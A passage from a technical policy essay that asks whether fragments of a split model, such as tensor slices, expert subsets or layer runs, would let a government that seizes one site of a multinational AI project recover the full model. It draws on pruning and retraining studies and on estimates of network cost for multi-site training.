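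Engineers could accidentally change this. Sending tokens between countries is slow, so they'd have a reason to put experts that often work on the same tokens at the same site. These experts probably share a field, so each site would gradually specialize. A site with most of the coding experts would be much more useful to its holder than its share of the weights suggests.

### Models designed to come apart

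Some developers train experts to work separately. The Allen Institute for AI released FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts model of this kind, in 2025. Organisations that don't want to share their data can each train an expert on it, starting from a common public model, and add that expert to the combined model. Users can include or leave out any expert without further training.

This would be a poor design for a multinational project that relies on splitting the weights. If each country trained its own experts in this way and kept them at its own site, a government that seized the site would have a complete model made up of the common base and its own experts. That model would need no repair and would lack only what the other countries' experts add. The base would matter more than the experts, because a good base would already make the fragment useful.

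The experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model are trained together, so each one learns to add to the output of the others. REAP and OptEP find which experts the model can do without for a particular kind of text, but they don't change how the experts work together.

A modular design makes training across countries easier because sites that train separate experts exchange far less data. A project could therefore adopt one to save bandwidth and end up with a model whose fragments are useful on their own, even if nobody intended that.

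### Removing hidden units instead of experts

A slice contains some hidden units from every expert, while a subset contains whole experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* is a rare direct comparison of these two ways to shrink a model. The researchers removed the least important hidden units, by the same measure as above, and kept the attention heads, routers and shared experts intact. They then compared the resulting models with published ones from which REAP had removed the same fraction of whole experts.

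They ranked the units in two ways. One adds up each unit's importance across eleven fields. The other uses its importance in the field where it matters most, so that no field dominates. The table shows the average score on eleven tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Model | Share held | Full model | Whole experts (REAP) | Hidden units, added up | Hidden units, best field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
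| GLM-4.7-Flash | 75% | 74.7 | 69.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 78.5 | 60.8 | 52.7 | 40.2 |

With three quarters of GLM-4.7-Flash kept, the better way of choosing units beat REAP by 2.9 points. Nearly all of the gain came on tests of general knowledge. The unit-pruned model scored 69.4% on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, against 61.6% for the REAP model, and 68.1% against 55.4% on a similar exam in Chinese. On two programming tests, the models scored within 1.2 points of each other.

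With half of Qwen3-30B, whole experts did clearly better. The choice of sample text affects this comparison a good deal, because the REAP models were made with different text. When the researchers picked Qwen3-30B's units using sample text from five fields that involve writing answers, instead of all eleven, its score on MBPP, a programming test, rose from 4.0% to 66.8%. Across all the tests, it kept an average of 70% of the full model's performance, up from 61% but still below REAP's 77%.

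These results overstate how well a slice would perform. The researchers ranked all the units in a layer together, so they could keep most of one expert and almost nothing of another, whereas a slice takes the same fraction of every expert. The closest comparison is an older method, Fisher pruning, which picks units separately within each expert. With half of the units, it scored about 29 on Qwen3-30B and 30–31 on GLM-4.7-Flash, far below both ways of ranking the units together. But it used text from a single mathematics or programming test, which probably explains part of the difference.

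The unit-pruned models also kept every attention head, while a half slice lacks half of them, and that loss does serious damage by itself. The best half of the experts is therefore probably much better than the best half slice. Three quarters of the experts and a three-quarter slice would perform similarly if the slice kept all its heads, but a real slice would lack a quarter of them.

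## How much training does each fragment save?

A government that seizes a site can also use the chips there to train its fragment further, which is the task that Martic and colleagues call model completion. They assume that whoever attempts it has all of the original training data, and they define its hardness, the retraining cost as a fraction of the original cost, as

hardness(α) = min over T′ of the average of C′(ℓ_α) / C(ℓ_α)

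C(ℓ_α) is the number of steps the original training took to reduce the model's error to ℓ_α, and C′(ℓ_α) is the number of steps it takes to reach that error starting from the fragment. T′ ranges over the available retraining methods, and the average covers random variation between runs. The result lies between 0 and 1, because the holder can always ignore the fragment and train from scratch.

The number α sets how much of the performance has to come back:

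ℓ_α = α ℓ* + (1 − α) L₀

where ℓ* is the error of the trained model and L₀ the error of an untrained one. Suppose an untrained image classifier gets 99.9% of its answers wrong and the trained one gets 25% wrong. Full recovery, α = 1, means returning to 25%, while α = 0.9 means reaching 32.5%. For α = 0.9, the formula compares the retraining cost with what it took to reach 32.5% the first time, which is usually much less than the cost of the whole run.

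### What it cost to replace a missing layer

Martic and colleagues trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and several agents that play computer games. They then reset one layer or block of each network to random values and retrained it. The table shows four cases of full recovery, using the median run for the better of the retraining methods they tried.

| Network | Missing part | Share of weights held | Cost of full recovery |
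|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | First layer | 99.9% | 39% |
| AlexNet (images) | Largest layer | 35% | 41% |
| A3C (Atari games) | First layer | 99.4% | 66% |
| A3C (Atari games) | Largest layer | 7% | 33% |

Restoring the game-playing agent took less training with 7% of its weights than with 99.4%. Martic and colleagues conclude that the type and place of the missing part matter more than its size. Later layers build on the output of earlier ones, so if the first layer is missing, the rest are useless until the network has relearned it.

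In some networks, partial recovery took much less training than full recovery. ResNet50 needed 2–15% of the original steps to regain 90% of its progress and about 35% to regain all of it. Like a transformer, ResNet50 adds each block's output to a running total, so the rest of the sum remains when a block is missing.

Martic and colleagues found that full recovery took about 40% of the original training in many settings, but this figure probably depends partly on the retraining schedule. Training schedules cut the learning rate (the size of each update) at fixed points, and accuracy usually jumps after each cut. In ResNet50's retraining, the last cut came after 20,000 steps, a third of the original run. Full recovery took 34–36% of the original training whichever part was missing, so the network seems to have recovered soon after that cut every time. An earlier cut might have reduced the training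 needed. Martic and colleagues describe their results as upper bounds and think that much faster methods probably exist.

Game-playing agents were harder to restore than image classifiers because they learn from their own play, and a damaged agent plays badly. Rainbow, another Atari agent, stores its most recent million moves. Replacing its second layer took 39% of the original training when the researchers kept the trained agent's stored moves, and 70% when they erased them.

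This matters for language models because developers now train them partly on the models' own attempts at problems. A broken fragment would produce few good attempts, but a host that had saved the full model's answers at its site could train on those instead.

### Does dropout make a slice easy to complete?

A slice lacks part of every layer. Martic and colleagues didn't test this kind of loss, but they expected it to be easy to repair because dropout makes networks resilient to missing units.

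However, dropout is weak evidence that a network can tolerate losing as many units as the holder of a slice lacks. In a layer with 4,096 hidden units and a typical dropout rate of 10%, each training step switches off about 410 units, with a standard deviation of 19. A half slice lacks 2,048 units, which is 85 standard deviations above the average, so the network has never trained with that many missing. Dropout also switches off different units at each step, whereas a slice always lacks the same ones.

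The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a small subnetwork accounts for most of a trained network's performance. Someone who had that subnetwork could trivially complete the model, but an arbitrary slice would contain only a fraction of it.

There is better evidence that losing part of every layer is easier to repair than losing whole layers. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) cut NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B roughly in half in two ways and retrained both versions on 1.8 billion tokens. The version that lost 16 of its 32 layers kept 9.4 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 8.6. The version with narrower layers reached a better perplexity, 7.8, with only 7.7 billion parameters. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) applies the same method to Llama 3.1 8B, where narrowing also gave better accuracy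 than removing layers.

So Martic and colleagues may be right about which loss is easier to repair, even though dropout doesn't show it. But NVIDIA's researchers chose which parts to keep, used the full model as a teacher during retraining, and wanted a smaller model. Someone holding a fragment might also want a smaller model, or might want to restore the original, which is much more work.

### Training a slice as a smaller model

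A slice is already a complete small transformer, so the holder can train it directly. The best evidence on arbitrary parts comes from image models. In *Initializing Models with Larger Ones*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) filled a small vision transformer with weights from one with twice the width and four times as many parameters. They then trained the small model on CIFAR-100, a standard image-classification benchmark with 100 categories.

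| Starting weights | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Random values | 72.3% |
| Evenly spaced positions | 81.4% |
| Consecutive positions | 81.6% |
| Random positions, the same in every matrix | 81.7% |
| Random positions, different in every matrix | 77.4% |
| Positions with the largest weights | 79.5% |

An arbitrary part worked as well as any other, as long as it came from the same positions in every matrix. Consecutive positions are the closest match to a slice, because they include some attention heads whole and leave out others. The small model needed only a third as many passes through the data to match one that started from random values, which is a hardness of about one third for that model.

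The part helped less when it came from a larger model. The same small model reached 77.6% with 6% of a larger transformer's weights. Surprisingly, even 2% helped, raising it to 76.9%.

These experiments also narrowed the residual stream, which slicing doesn't do. They therefore resemble Google's two-way layouts, which leave a chip with no complete hidden unit. The chip's fragment can't run, but it may be a useful starting point for training if it covers the same entries of the stream in every layer.

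But image classification is a small task, and the large model had learned from many more images than CIFAR-100 contains. On ImageNet, a much bigger dataset, the head start raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, and by 1.1 points when Xu, Chen and colleagues trained for longer.

Samragh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023), in *Weight Subcloning*, report training up to four times faster. Their small vision transformer reached 70% accuracy on ImageNet in 10 passes through the data, compared with 40 from a random start. They also started a small GPT-2 language model with weights from a larger one. To choose which neurons to copy, they ran the large model on sample data and ranked its neurons by the size of their outputs. A holder of one fragment can't do this. In a separate test, the ranking clearly sped up training, so an arbitrary fragment would probably save less than the fourfold figure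 suggests.

A holder could still copy two details of their method. They trained the vision transformer with a learning rate 20 times lower than the best rate for a random start, because large updates destroy what the copied weights contain. They also scaled up the copied weights to keep each layer's outputs at their usual size. If a slice has 1/N of the units and their contributions are unrelated, its partial sum is about 1/√N as long as the full sum, so multiplying by √N restores the length. For a quarter slice, the factor is 2.

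Under the same assumption, the best multiplier for running an untrained slice was 1. When the slice will be trained, the aim is instead to keep the inputs to later layers at their original size, because the updates can then correct their direction.

### Retraining pruned language models

For language models, nearly all the evidence comes from chosen parts. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat pruning purely as a way to set a model's starting weights. They trained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B design on 200 billion tokens, pruned it, and retrained the pruned model on 50 billion more. They compared the retrained model with one of the same shape that started from random weights.

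One of the pruned models had nearly the shape of a slice. It kept the full residual stream and all 32 layers, but only 20 of 32 attention heads and 46% of the hidden units in each layer.

| Starting point | Further training | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average on eight multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 50 billion tokens | 11.3 | 57.7% |
| Random values | 250 billion tokens | 8.8 | 65.1% |
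| Chosen half of the trained model | 50 billion tokens | 8.0 | 66.5% |

The pruned half did better after 50 billion tokens than a half-sized model trained from scratch did after 250 billion, so it saved more than four fifths of the training. This is the most favourable result for someone holding a large slice.

The saving shrinks quickly as the share held gets smaller, though. When Xu, Lu and colleagues removed layers or narrowed the model, the advantage at equal training was much smaller for models with 38% or 25% of the weights, and it nearly vanished at 19%. It also shrank with longer retraining. Someone holding a sixteenth of a model might therefore save almost no training.

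Muralidharan and colleagues found a similar limit when they cut the 15-billion-parameter model to 4 billion, about a quarter of its size. They retrained the smaller model with and without the full model as a teacher. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. MMLU is the broad knowledge exam, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model with 4 billion parameters | Training tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
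|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 150 billion | 46.2% | 24.4% |
| Random start | 400 billion | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| Pruned, no teacher | 150 billion | 50.9% | 24.6% |
| Pruned, with teacher | 100 billion | 51.0% | 37.8% |

Without the teacher, the fragment beat a fresh model on HellaSwag even when the fresh model had 2.7 times as much training. On MMLU, the fragment still scored at chance. Training on 150 billion tokens didn't restore the knowledge in the removed three quarters of the model, and most of what remained in the kept quarter didn't help there either.

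A teacher makes such a difference because it gives the fragment much more to learn from. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which uses NVIDIA's method for a Polish-language model, minimises

L = KL(σ(z_t / T) ‖ σ(z_s / T))

where z_t and z_s are the scores that the full and the pruned model give to every possible next token, σ turns scores into probabilities, T controls how evenly the probabilities spread, and KL measures how far apart they are. Ordinary training shows a model only the token that came next, while this shows it how likely every alternative was.

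A holder doesn't have z_t, because computing it requires the full model. A host could have recorded it before the seizure, but that could take a lot of storage. Muralidharan and colleagues retrained their finished 4-billion-parameter model on 94 billion tokens. With DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary, recording every score for that many tokens would take about 24 petabytes at two bytes per score, though recording scores for only the few most likely tokens would take far less. The holder could also use an open-weight model as the teacher, but the fragment would then mostly learn to imitate a model the holder could already download.

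### Why "3% of the compute" doesn't apply to the original model

*Sheared LLaMA* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2023), the best-known result in this field, may alarm anyone who relies on splitting weights. The team cut LLaMA2-7B to 2.7 billion parameters and retrained it on 50 billion tokens. The smaller model beat open models of its size that had trained on up to a trillion tokens, using about 3% of the compute.

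But that is 3% of the compute needed to train a small model. The pruned model averaged 56.7% on eleven tests, compared with 64.6% for the 7-billion-parameter original, and scored 26.4% on MMLU, compared with 46.6%. Xia and colleagues produced a good small model with little compute, but they did not try to recover the large one.

One of their side experiments is encouraging for a holder. They varied how much effort went into choosing the parts of a 1.3-billion-parameter model while keeping the overall budget about the same. Before retraining, perplexity ranged from 8.0 for the most careful choice to 13.0 for the least careful. After a few billion more tokens, it ranged only from 7.1 to 7.5, so retraining can make up for a poor choice, at least on perplexity. However, even their least careful choice used measurements of the full model, and Muralidharan and colleagues found that better choices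 still gave better results through 1.8 billion tokens of retraining.

A holder doesn't need the original data to retrain a fragment. Meta never published LLaMA2's training data, so Xia and colleagues retrained their pruned model on a public collection. The retrained model was better on code than they would expect of a model of its size trained from scratch, and worse on general web text. A holder could therefore save time by training mostly on the kinds of text where the fragment had lost ability.

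### Restoring the original from a slice

To restore the original, the holder would have to add the missing heads and hidden units and train the whole model at its full size. None of the experiments on language models does this, but methods for growing networks exist. Xu, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work, including Net2Net and bert2BERT, that sped up the training of a larger network by starting it from the weights of a smaller one.

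The simplest method would be to fill the gaps with copies. A holder with a quarter slice could replace each hidden unit with four copies and divide their outgoing weights by four. The enlarged block would have the full number of units and compute exactly what the slice did. Small random changes to the copies would then let them learn different things.

This gives the holder a model of the right shape that starts no worse than the slice. But it contains no more information than the slice did, so training has to supply the rest. A quarter-sized fragment still scored at chance on MMLU after 150 billion tokens, so the hardness of restoring a large language model from a quarter slice is probably much closer to 1 than to the one third found for small image models. The estimate for a half slice is much less certain.

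### Refilling the missing experts

The holder of an expert subset could also fill the missing slots with copies of the experts it has. Sparse upcycling, an established technique, turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by copying its feed-forward block into every expert slot and then training further. *UMoE* (2026) describes a version for models that are already mixtures of experts. This version keeps the half of the experts that matter most for a chosen field, then fills each empty slot with a copy of a kept expert and of that expert's row in the router. The resulting model is the same size as the original and needs the same compute to run.

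Without random changes, a copy and its parent would receive the same tokens and learn the same things. *UMoE* recommends changing both. When the researchers changed only the copies, the router sent them fewer and fewer tokens during training, and performance got much worse.

This method is meant to specialise a working model, and it chooses which half to keep, so it doesn't show how well a random quarter would recover. A holder would have one advantage over someone with a pruned model, because the trunk includes the original router rows for the missing experts, which pruning normally removes. The holder could put a new expert in the slot, keep the old row, and train the new expert on the same kinds of tokens as its predecessor. It could also set the new experts' outgoing weights to zero at first, so that they add nothing and don't disturb the layers that still work.

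The new experts would learn slowly, because each would process only some of the text. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of the 256 experts in a layer, so an expert processes one token in 32 on average. If the holder trained on 94 billion tokens, each new expert would process about 3 billion.

Martic and colleagues compared retraining methods. In ResNet50, training only the missing part and freezing everything else was often the quicker way to recover up to 90% of the original progress, but they had to train the whole network to recover all of it. A holder might therefore train the new experts first and then the entire model.

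In the same comparison, the agent's first layer contained less than 1% of its weights but took the most training to replace. Super experts are also few, sit in early layers in some models, and affect every later layer. Replacing one could take far more training than its size suggests, unless the holder can restore the massive activation it produces by hand.

Before training a fragment, the holder should try retrying its failed answers. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) reports that a reasoning model with a quarter of its experts fails mostly by getting stuck in loops. Without any training, a penalty on repeated text recovered some of the lost problems, and stopping a looping answer and starting another recovered more. These fixes help a model that can still reason when it isn't looping. Random quarters of the Qwen3 models' experts solved almost nothing, so retrying may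 do little for a holder whose subset is just as bad.

An expert subset should save more training than a slice of the same size. Its attention and routing are intact, and in DeepSeek-V3 the trunk makes up nearly half of the weights used for each token. But both fragments lack the same fraction of the feed-forward weights, which make up most of the model. If most of the remaining training goes to relearning what those weights contained, the advantage could be small.

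### How to measure it

None of this work measures how much training it takes to restore a large mixture-of-experts model from a subset of its experts, and such a measurement may not exist. It wouldn't be hard to make one with a small open model such as OLMoE, whose developers published its training data along with its weights.

Researchers could keep the trunk and a random half, quarter or sixteenth of the experts in every layer, then refill the empty slots with random values or with altered copies. They would train each version on the original data and record how many tokens it needed to regain 80%, 90% and all of the original progress. They could then repeat the test with arbitrary slices of the same model to compare the two kinds of fragment directly.

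The researchers would need several random draws for each share, because one draw might contain a super expert that another lacks. They should also have the model write out solutions to problems, since perplexity can recover long before reasoning does. They would have to repeat the test on models of different sizes, because a multinational project's model would be hundreds of times larger than OLMoE. The experiment would take at most a few dozen training runs of a small model.

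### Is a fragment better than a free model?

A fragment's holder, like anyone else, can download an open-weight model instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best of these were about four months behind the best closed models.

For example, the quarter of Nemotron-4 has 2.6 billion parameters apart from its embedding table, compared with 2.5 billion for Phi-2, a free model from Microsoft.

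| Model | Parameters without embeddings | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Nemotron-4, retrained without a teacher | 2.6 billion | 24.6% |
| Quarter of Nemotron-4, retrained with a teacher | 2.6 billion | 37.8% |
| Finished version, pruned in two steps with a teacher | 2.6 billion | 58.6% |
| Phi-2 | 2.5 billion | 57.5% |
| Qwen2, free from Alibaba | 1.3 billion | 56.5% |

The first row of the table shows the holder's position. After 150 billion tokens of training, the holder's fragment scores no better than guessing, while a free model of the same size gets more than half of the questions right. Even NVIDIA's best result, which came from choosing which quarter of the model to keep and training it with the full model as a teacher, only matched Phi-2. The holder can instead download the free models, which have already been trained on at least 1.4 trillion tokens.

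Nemotron-4 15B was an ordinary model for 2024, with an MMLU score of 66.6%, so a quarter of it offered little that free models lacked. A quarter of a model far ahead of any public one might be worth more, but at current sizes the free alternative is also much stronger. A quarter of the experts in a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, plus the trunk, comes to about 410 billion weights, while the complete V4-Flash is free and has 284 billion.

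For restoring the original, the holder's chips matter as much as its weights. If the original run took M months on all the project's chips, and the holder has a fraction c of them, restoring the model takes about

hardness × M / c

months. The table assumes a three-month run, and that the holder can use its chips, which the kill switches in Forethought's plan might prevent.

| Share of the chips | From scratch | Hardness 0.8 | Hardness 0.4 |
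|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 months | 4.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 1/16 | 48 months | 38 months | 19 months |

If open models stay about four months behind, a smaller founder would do better to wait for an open model than to rebuild the joint model, even at a hardness of 0.4. The US, with half the chips, would save up to 3.6 months compared with training from scratch, and would beat the open models only at a hardness below about two thirds.

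But the four-month lag applies to today's companies. A project that pooled the resources of nine countries might be years ahead of any open model, and governments might stop companies from releasing strong ones. Waiting for an open model would then be a much worse option, and a country with half of the chips could find it worthwhile to seize even a fragment that saved a fifth of the training.

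## Would a real multi-country run be split in either way?

A real multi-country run probably wouldn't be split in either way, because tensor and expert parallelism both require the sites to exchange data in nearly every layer. That works over the short cables inside a data centre, but much less well over 1,000 kilometres of fibre. Companies that train one model in several places usually give each place a complete copy. A government that seized such a site would have the whole model, so the usefulness of a slice or an expert subset wouldn't matter.

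A project whose members distrusted one another might still pay for a split, so it helps to know what one would cost.

### What distance costs

A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, so a message between sites 1,000 km apart takes at least 5 milliseconds. Suppose two such sites share a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions (61 layers and a residual stream of 7,168 numbers) and send each number as two bytes.

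Under tensor parallelism, the sites add their partial sums twice per layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward block. Neither can start the next block until the other's numbers arrive. A forward pass (one trip through all the layers) therefore includes at least

61 layers × 2 exchanges × 5 ms = 0.61 seconds

of waiting. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights and takes as many exchanges again. Real links are slower than this minimum. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centres in Chicago and Virginia, about 1,000 km apart, which would roughly double the wait.

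In each exchange, each site sends 7,168 × 2 = 14,336 bytes per token. Over both passes, that comes to

14,336 bytes × 2 exchanges × 61 layers × 2 passes = 3.5 megabytes

per training token in each direction. A training step on ten million tokens moves about 35 terabytes each way, which takes 28 seconds on a link that carries 10 terabits per second.

Under expert parallelism, a token's vector crosses between sites only if at least one of its chosen experts is at the other site. DeepSeek-V3 picks eight experts for each token in each expert layer. If each site holds a random half of the experts, fewer than one token in 250 has all eight at its own site. Nearly every token therefore has to cross in each of the 58 expert layers, and its result has to come back, so a forward pass spends 58 × 10 ms = 0.58 seconds waiting, almost as long as before.

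The traffic between sites depends on the software. If it sends each vector across once, adds up the remote experts' outputs at their site and returns only the sum, it moves about half as much data as tensor parallelism. If it sends a separate copy to each remote expert and returns each output separately, it moves nearly twice as much as tensor parallelism. Adding up the outputs first also makes it harder for a host to record what individual experts at other sites produce.

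The table compares these two splits with two other arrangements. In one, each site holds a run of consecutive layers. In the other, each site holds a whole copy of the model, and the sites exchange their proposed weight changes once per step, at four bytes per weight.

| Division between two sites | Wait per forward pass | Data sent each way, ten-million-token step | Time at 10 Tbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
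| Tensor parallelism | 0.61 s | 35 TB | 28 s |
| Expert parallelism, outputs added first | 0.58 s | 17 TB | 13 s |
| Expert parallelism, one copy per expert | 0.58 s | 67 TB | 53 s |
| Consecutive layers | 0.005 s | 0.14 TB | 0.1 s |
| A whole copy at each site | none | 2.7 TB | 2 s |

Another advantage of whole copies is that their traffic doesn't grow with the number of tokens in a step. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 trained on up to 63 million tokens per step. At that size, tensor parallelism would need 176 seconds per step on the same link, while whole copies would still need two.

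A rich project could buy enough bandwidth. *Multicluster training*, a page of engineering notes, quotes Microsoft's claim that its network between data centres can carry up to 400 terabits per second, which would cut the 28 seconds to 0.7. Epoch AI estimates that a 4,800 km network joining 23 American sites at 6,000 terabits per second would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Bandwidth across oceans is scarcer, with the whole MAREA cable under the Atlantic carrying 200 terabits per second.

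Spending more money cannot shorten the delay, though. A forward pass under tensor parallelism would take at least 6 seconds between sites 10,000 km apart, roughly the distance across the Pacific.

### Why serving suffers more than training

One training pass can process many tokens together, which spreads the wait over all of them. In Epoch AI's hypothetical run, a step takes about 5 seconds, so the 1.2 seconds of waiting in one forward and one backward pass would be tolerable. However, chips rarely have enough memory to process their whole share of a step at once. They process it in smaller pieces, and each piece adds the full delay unless the chips work on other pieces while they wait.

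Serving cannot avoid the delay in this way, because a model writes one token at a time, and each token needs a new forward pass that depends on the previous one. At 0.61 seconds per token, each user would wait 1.7 hours for a 10,000-token answer. The link would be almost idle, since 10 terabits per second is enough for about 700,000 tokens per second. The project could therefore serve a huge number of users at once, despite the long wait for each.

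Slow writing also delays the part of training that uses the model's own attempts at problems. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a very large run to go to such attempts and to synthetic data. Its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that INTELLECT-2, which the company Prime Intellect trained in this way over the internet, used four times as much compute to generate attempts as to learn from them. A model split by tensor or expert parallelism would write every attempt at under two tokens per second. A site with a whole copy writes at full speed and only occasionally needs new weights. With some methods, the copy that writes the attempts can be two to five updates behind.

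### What companies do now

NVIDIA's engineers advise against tensor and expert parallelism between data centres, because both need frequent exchanges over fast links. They recommend data and pipeline parallelism instead. In a test, they trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips, half in Chicago and half in Virginia, at over 96% of the speed of a single site.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes data-parallel training across groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres. Google had also trained Gemini Ultra this way, splitting the model across the chips in each group and giving each group a copy, according to HackerNoon's *Gemini*, a reprint of the company's earlier report. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, but the notes that record this don't describe how it divided the work. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI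 governance, predicts that power shortages will make multi-site training more common and also names data parallelism as the method.

Newer methods need far less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google method in which each site trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. The software divides the weights into 24 pieces and synchronises one per step, so each is synchronised every 24 steps. The paper reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, thousands of times slower than the 10-terabit link above. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Average test accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

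The model is split into 24 pieces only to spread out the traffic, and every site has all of them. If a government seized one site, it would have a complete model within a few dozen steps of the shared version, along with the chips to continue training it. Each site also keeps a second copy in its servers' ordinary memory.

The method is also attractive to a multinational project because the other sites carry on when one drops out. In one simulation with eight sites and 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, 88% of the computing capacity did useful work, compared with 58% for a single synchronised run. If every site held a whole copy, a host that seized its site would get the entire model and barely interrupt the other members, whereas seizing one site of a split model would get it only a fragment and stop the project.

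Experts have occasionally been placed on separate machines connected by slow links, as in Learning@home and SPES, two systems named by Epoch AI. But according to Long's *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Learning@home had been demonstrated only up to 257 million parameters. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet, by any method, used about 1,000 times less compute than was used to train the largest models.

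### Putting modules at separate sites

Some designs avoid both whole copies and constant traffic. *DiPaCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built from interchangeable modules, each made of several consecutive layers. The largest version has two levels of 16 modules each, and a path uses one module from each level, giving 256 possible paths. The router reads the first 32 tokens of a document and sends the whole document down one path, whereas an ordinary mixture-of-experts model chooses experts for every token in every layer.

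A site trains one path at a time. Every few hundred steps, the sites that share a module combine their changes to it, so no site has to hold the full model. Each path has 150 million parameters. The model nearly matched an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model in 45% less training time, but used more total compute. Choosing a new path every 64 tokens and stopping training early on some paths closed the remaining gap.

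A holder of one path has about a sixteenth of the weights, and they form a complete working model. On documents that belong to that path, it performs exactly as well as the full system, because the full system would use only that path. It should also work to some extent on other documents, since every path started from the same trained 150-million-parameter model.

A site that trained many paths would hold much more of the model than its share of the paths suggests, because paths share modules. Sixteen well-chosen paths contain all 32 modules, and therefore the whole model. A site that trained a random quarter of the 256 paths would have every module about three times out of four. A random sixteenth of the paths would contain about 21 of the 32 modules. These figures are calculated from the layout, not measured.

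The project could keep each module at its home site and train only paths that stay within one site, but then the sites would learn nothing from one another and end up with separate, smaller models. Exchanging modules improves the joint model but also gives each host copies of the other sites' modules. Douillard, Feng and colleagues also let any free machine take the next path in a queue, so a host that saved its work could collect more modules during the run.

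### Why Pluralis cuts by layers

Pluralis Research, a company, wants many strangers to train and serve a model together and share the income. Pluralis researcher Long argued in 2024 that this works only if no participant can take a copy of the model, because anyone who could would set up a cheaper service elsewhere.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) gives each participant a run of consecutive layers. Participants exchange data only with their neighbours, whereas cutting inside layers (tensor parallelism) would require all those sharing a layer to exchange data with one another. The table above shows that splitting a model between layers across two sites needs a tiny fraction of tensor parallelism's traffic.

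Their main worry is a participant who repeatedly leaves and rejoins under new names until it has collected every part. To prevent this, the software regularly changes the coordinates in which neighbouring parts communicate. If V is the last matrix of one part and U the first matrix of the next, it picks a random invertible matrix T and sets

V ← VT and U ← T⁻¹U

The product VU stays the same because T and T⁻¹ cancel out. The participants then discard T.

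For example, suppose the first part sends the vector (4, 3), and T is a rotation that turns it into (−3, 4). The second part's new matrix undoes the rotation and recovers (4, 3). If a thief combined the old first part with the new second part, the second part would receive (4, 3) and turn it into (3, −4), and every later layer would work on the wrong vector.

With two small models, 10,000 changes left perplexity essentially unchanged. Making one change every 30 seconds slowed serving by about 3%. When Long and colleagues combined layers from different times into one model, its perplexity started above 60,000. Retraining that model to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch. That is a model-completion hardness of about 0.6 for someone who has every part of the model.

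This probably overstates the protection for a model split between countries. Long and colleagues treated every layer as a separate part, so the coordinates were wrong at every boundary between layers. A model spread over nine sites has only eight boundaries, and a thief might repair those by training eight matrices and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

A host government also has an advantage over an outsider with occasional access. It can save its own part after every change, so it will have a version that matches any part it steals from another site. With two sites, the changes therefore give no protection against such a host. With nine, the host would have to steal matching versions of the other eight parts, which is much harder than collecting them one by one over several months.

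The changes don't make a single fragment less useful, because a part taken at one moment is intact and its holder can try to rebuild the missing layers around it. In principle, the same method should work for slices, because every site could change the coordinates of the residual stream at the same time, but Long and colleagues tested only layer cuts. They also ran their tests on a single machine and assumed that most participants are honest.

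### How the layout changes what a fragment is worth

If a project accepted the delays and split its model by experts, it would still have to decide which country holds which experts. No experiment has compared such layouts between countries, so what follows is inference from the network overhead described above and the pruning results.

The location of the trunk matters most. Because DeepSeek-V3's trunk does nearly half the computation for each token, two sites could share the computation fairly evenly if one ran the whole trunk and the other ran all the routed experts. The traffic and delay would be the same as under plain expert parallelism, since each token's vector already has to travel to the other site and back in every expert layer. The second site would hold nearly all the weights but, like the expert-only machines described earlier, would not have a working model.

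This agreement would look strange, and its security would depend on how hard it is to train a new trunk around finished experts. Nobody seems to have measured that, and the trunk may not be easy to replace just because it is small.

The project could also slice the trunk, so that no site has all of attention. That would add one more exchange per layer and raise the wait for a forward pass from 0.58 to about 0.9 seconds.

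Copying busy experts to several sites hardly reduces traffic. Suppose two sites each keep a copy of the 32 busiest of the 256 experts in a layer, and half of all choices fall on those 32. A chosen expert is then at the token's own site 75% of the time, but all eight experts chosen for a token are there only 0.75⁸, or 10%, of the time. The other 90% of tokens still have to cross between sites. Copying also raises each site's share of the layer's experts from 50% to 56%, and the added experts are the ones the model uses most. A project should therefore copy busy experts only within a site.

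Spreading the super experts over several sites adds no network traffic, as long as the load-balancing software doesn't move them afterwards. But it would give little protection if a holder could restore the missing massive activations by hand.

If the experts were sliced as well, a holder's router could choose the right experts, but each expert would produce only part of its output. With two sites, this needs no more traffic than plain expert parallelism, because the token's vector crosses once, the remote site computes its part of all eight outputs, and one sum comes back. With sixteen equal sites, it needs much more traffic, because every token has to be sent to all fifteen other sites instead of about six.

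### Protecting the stored weights

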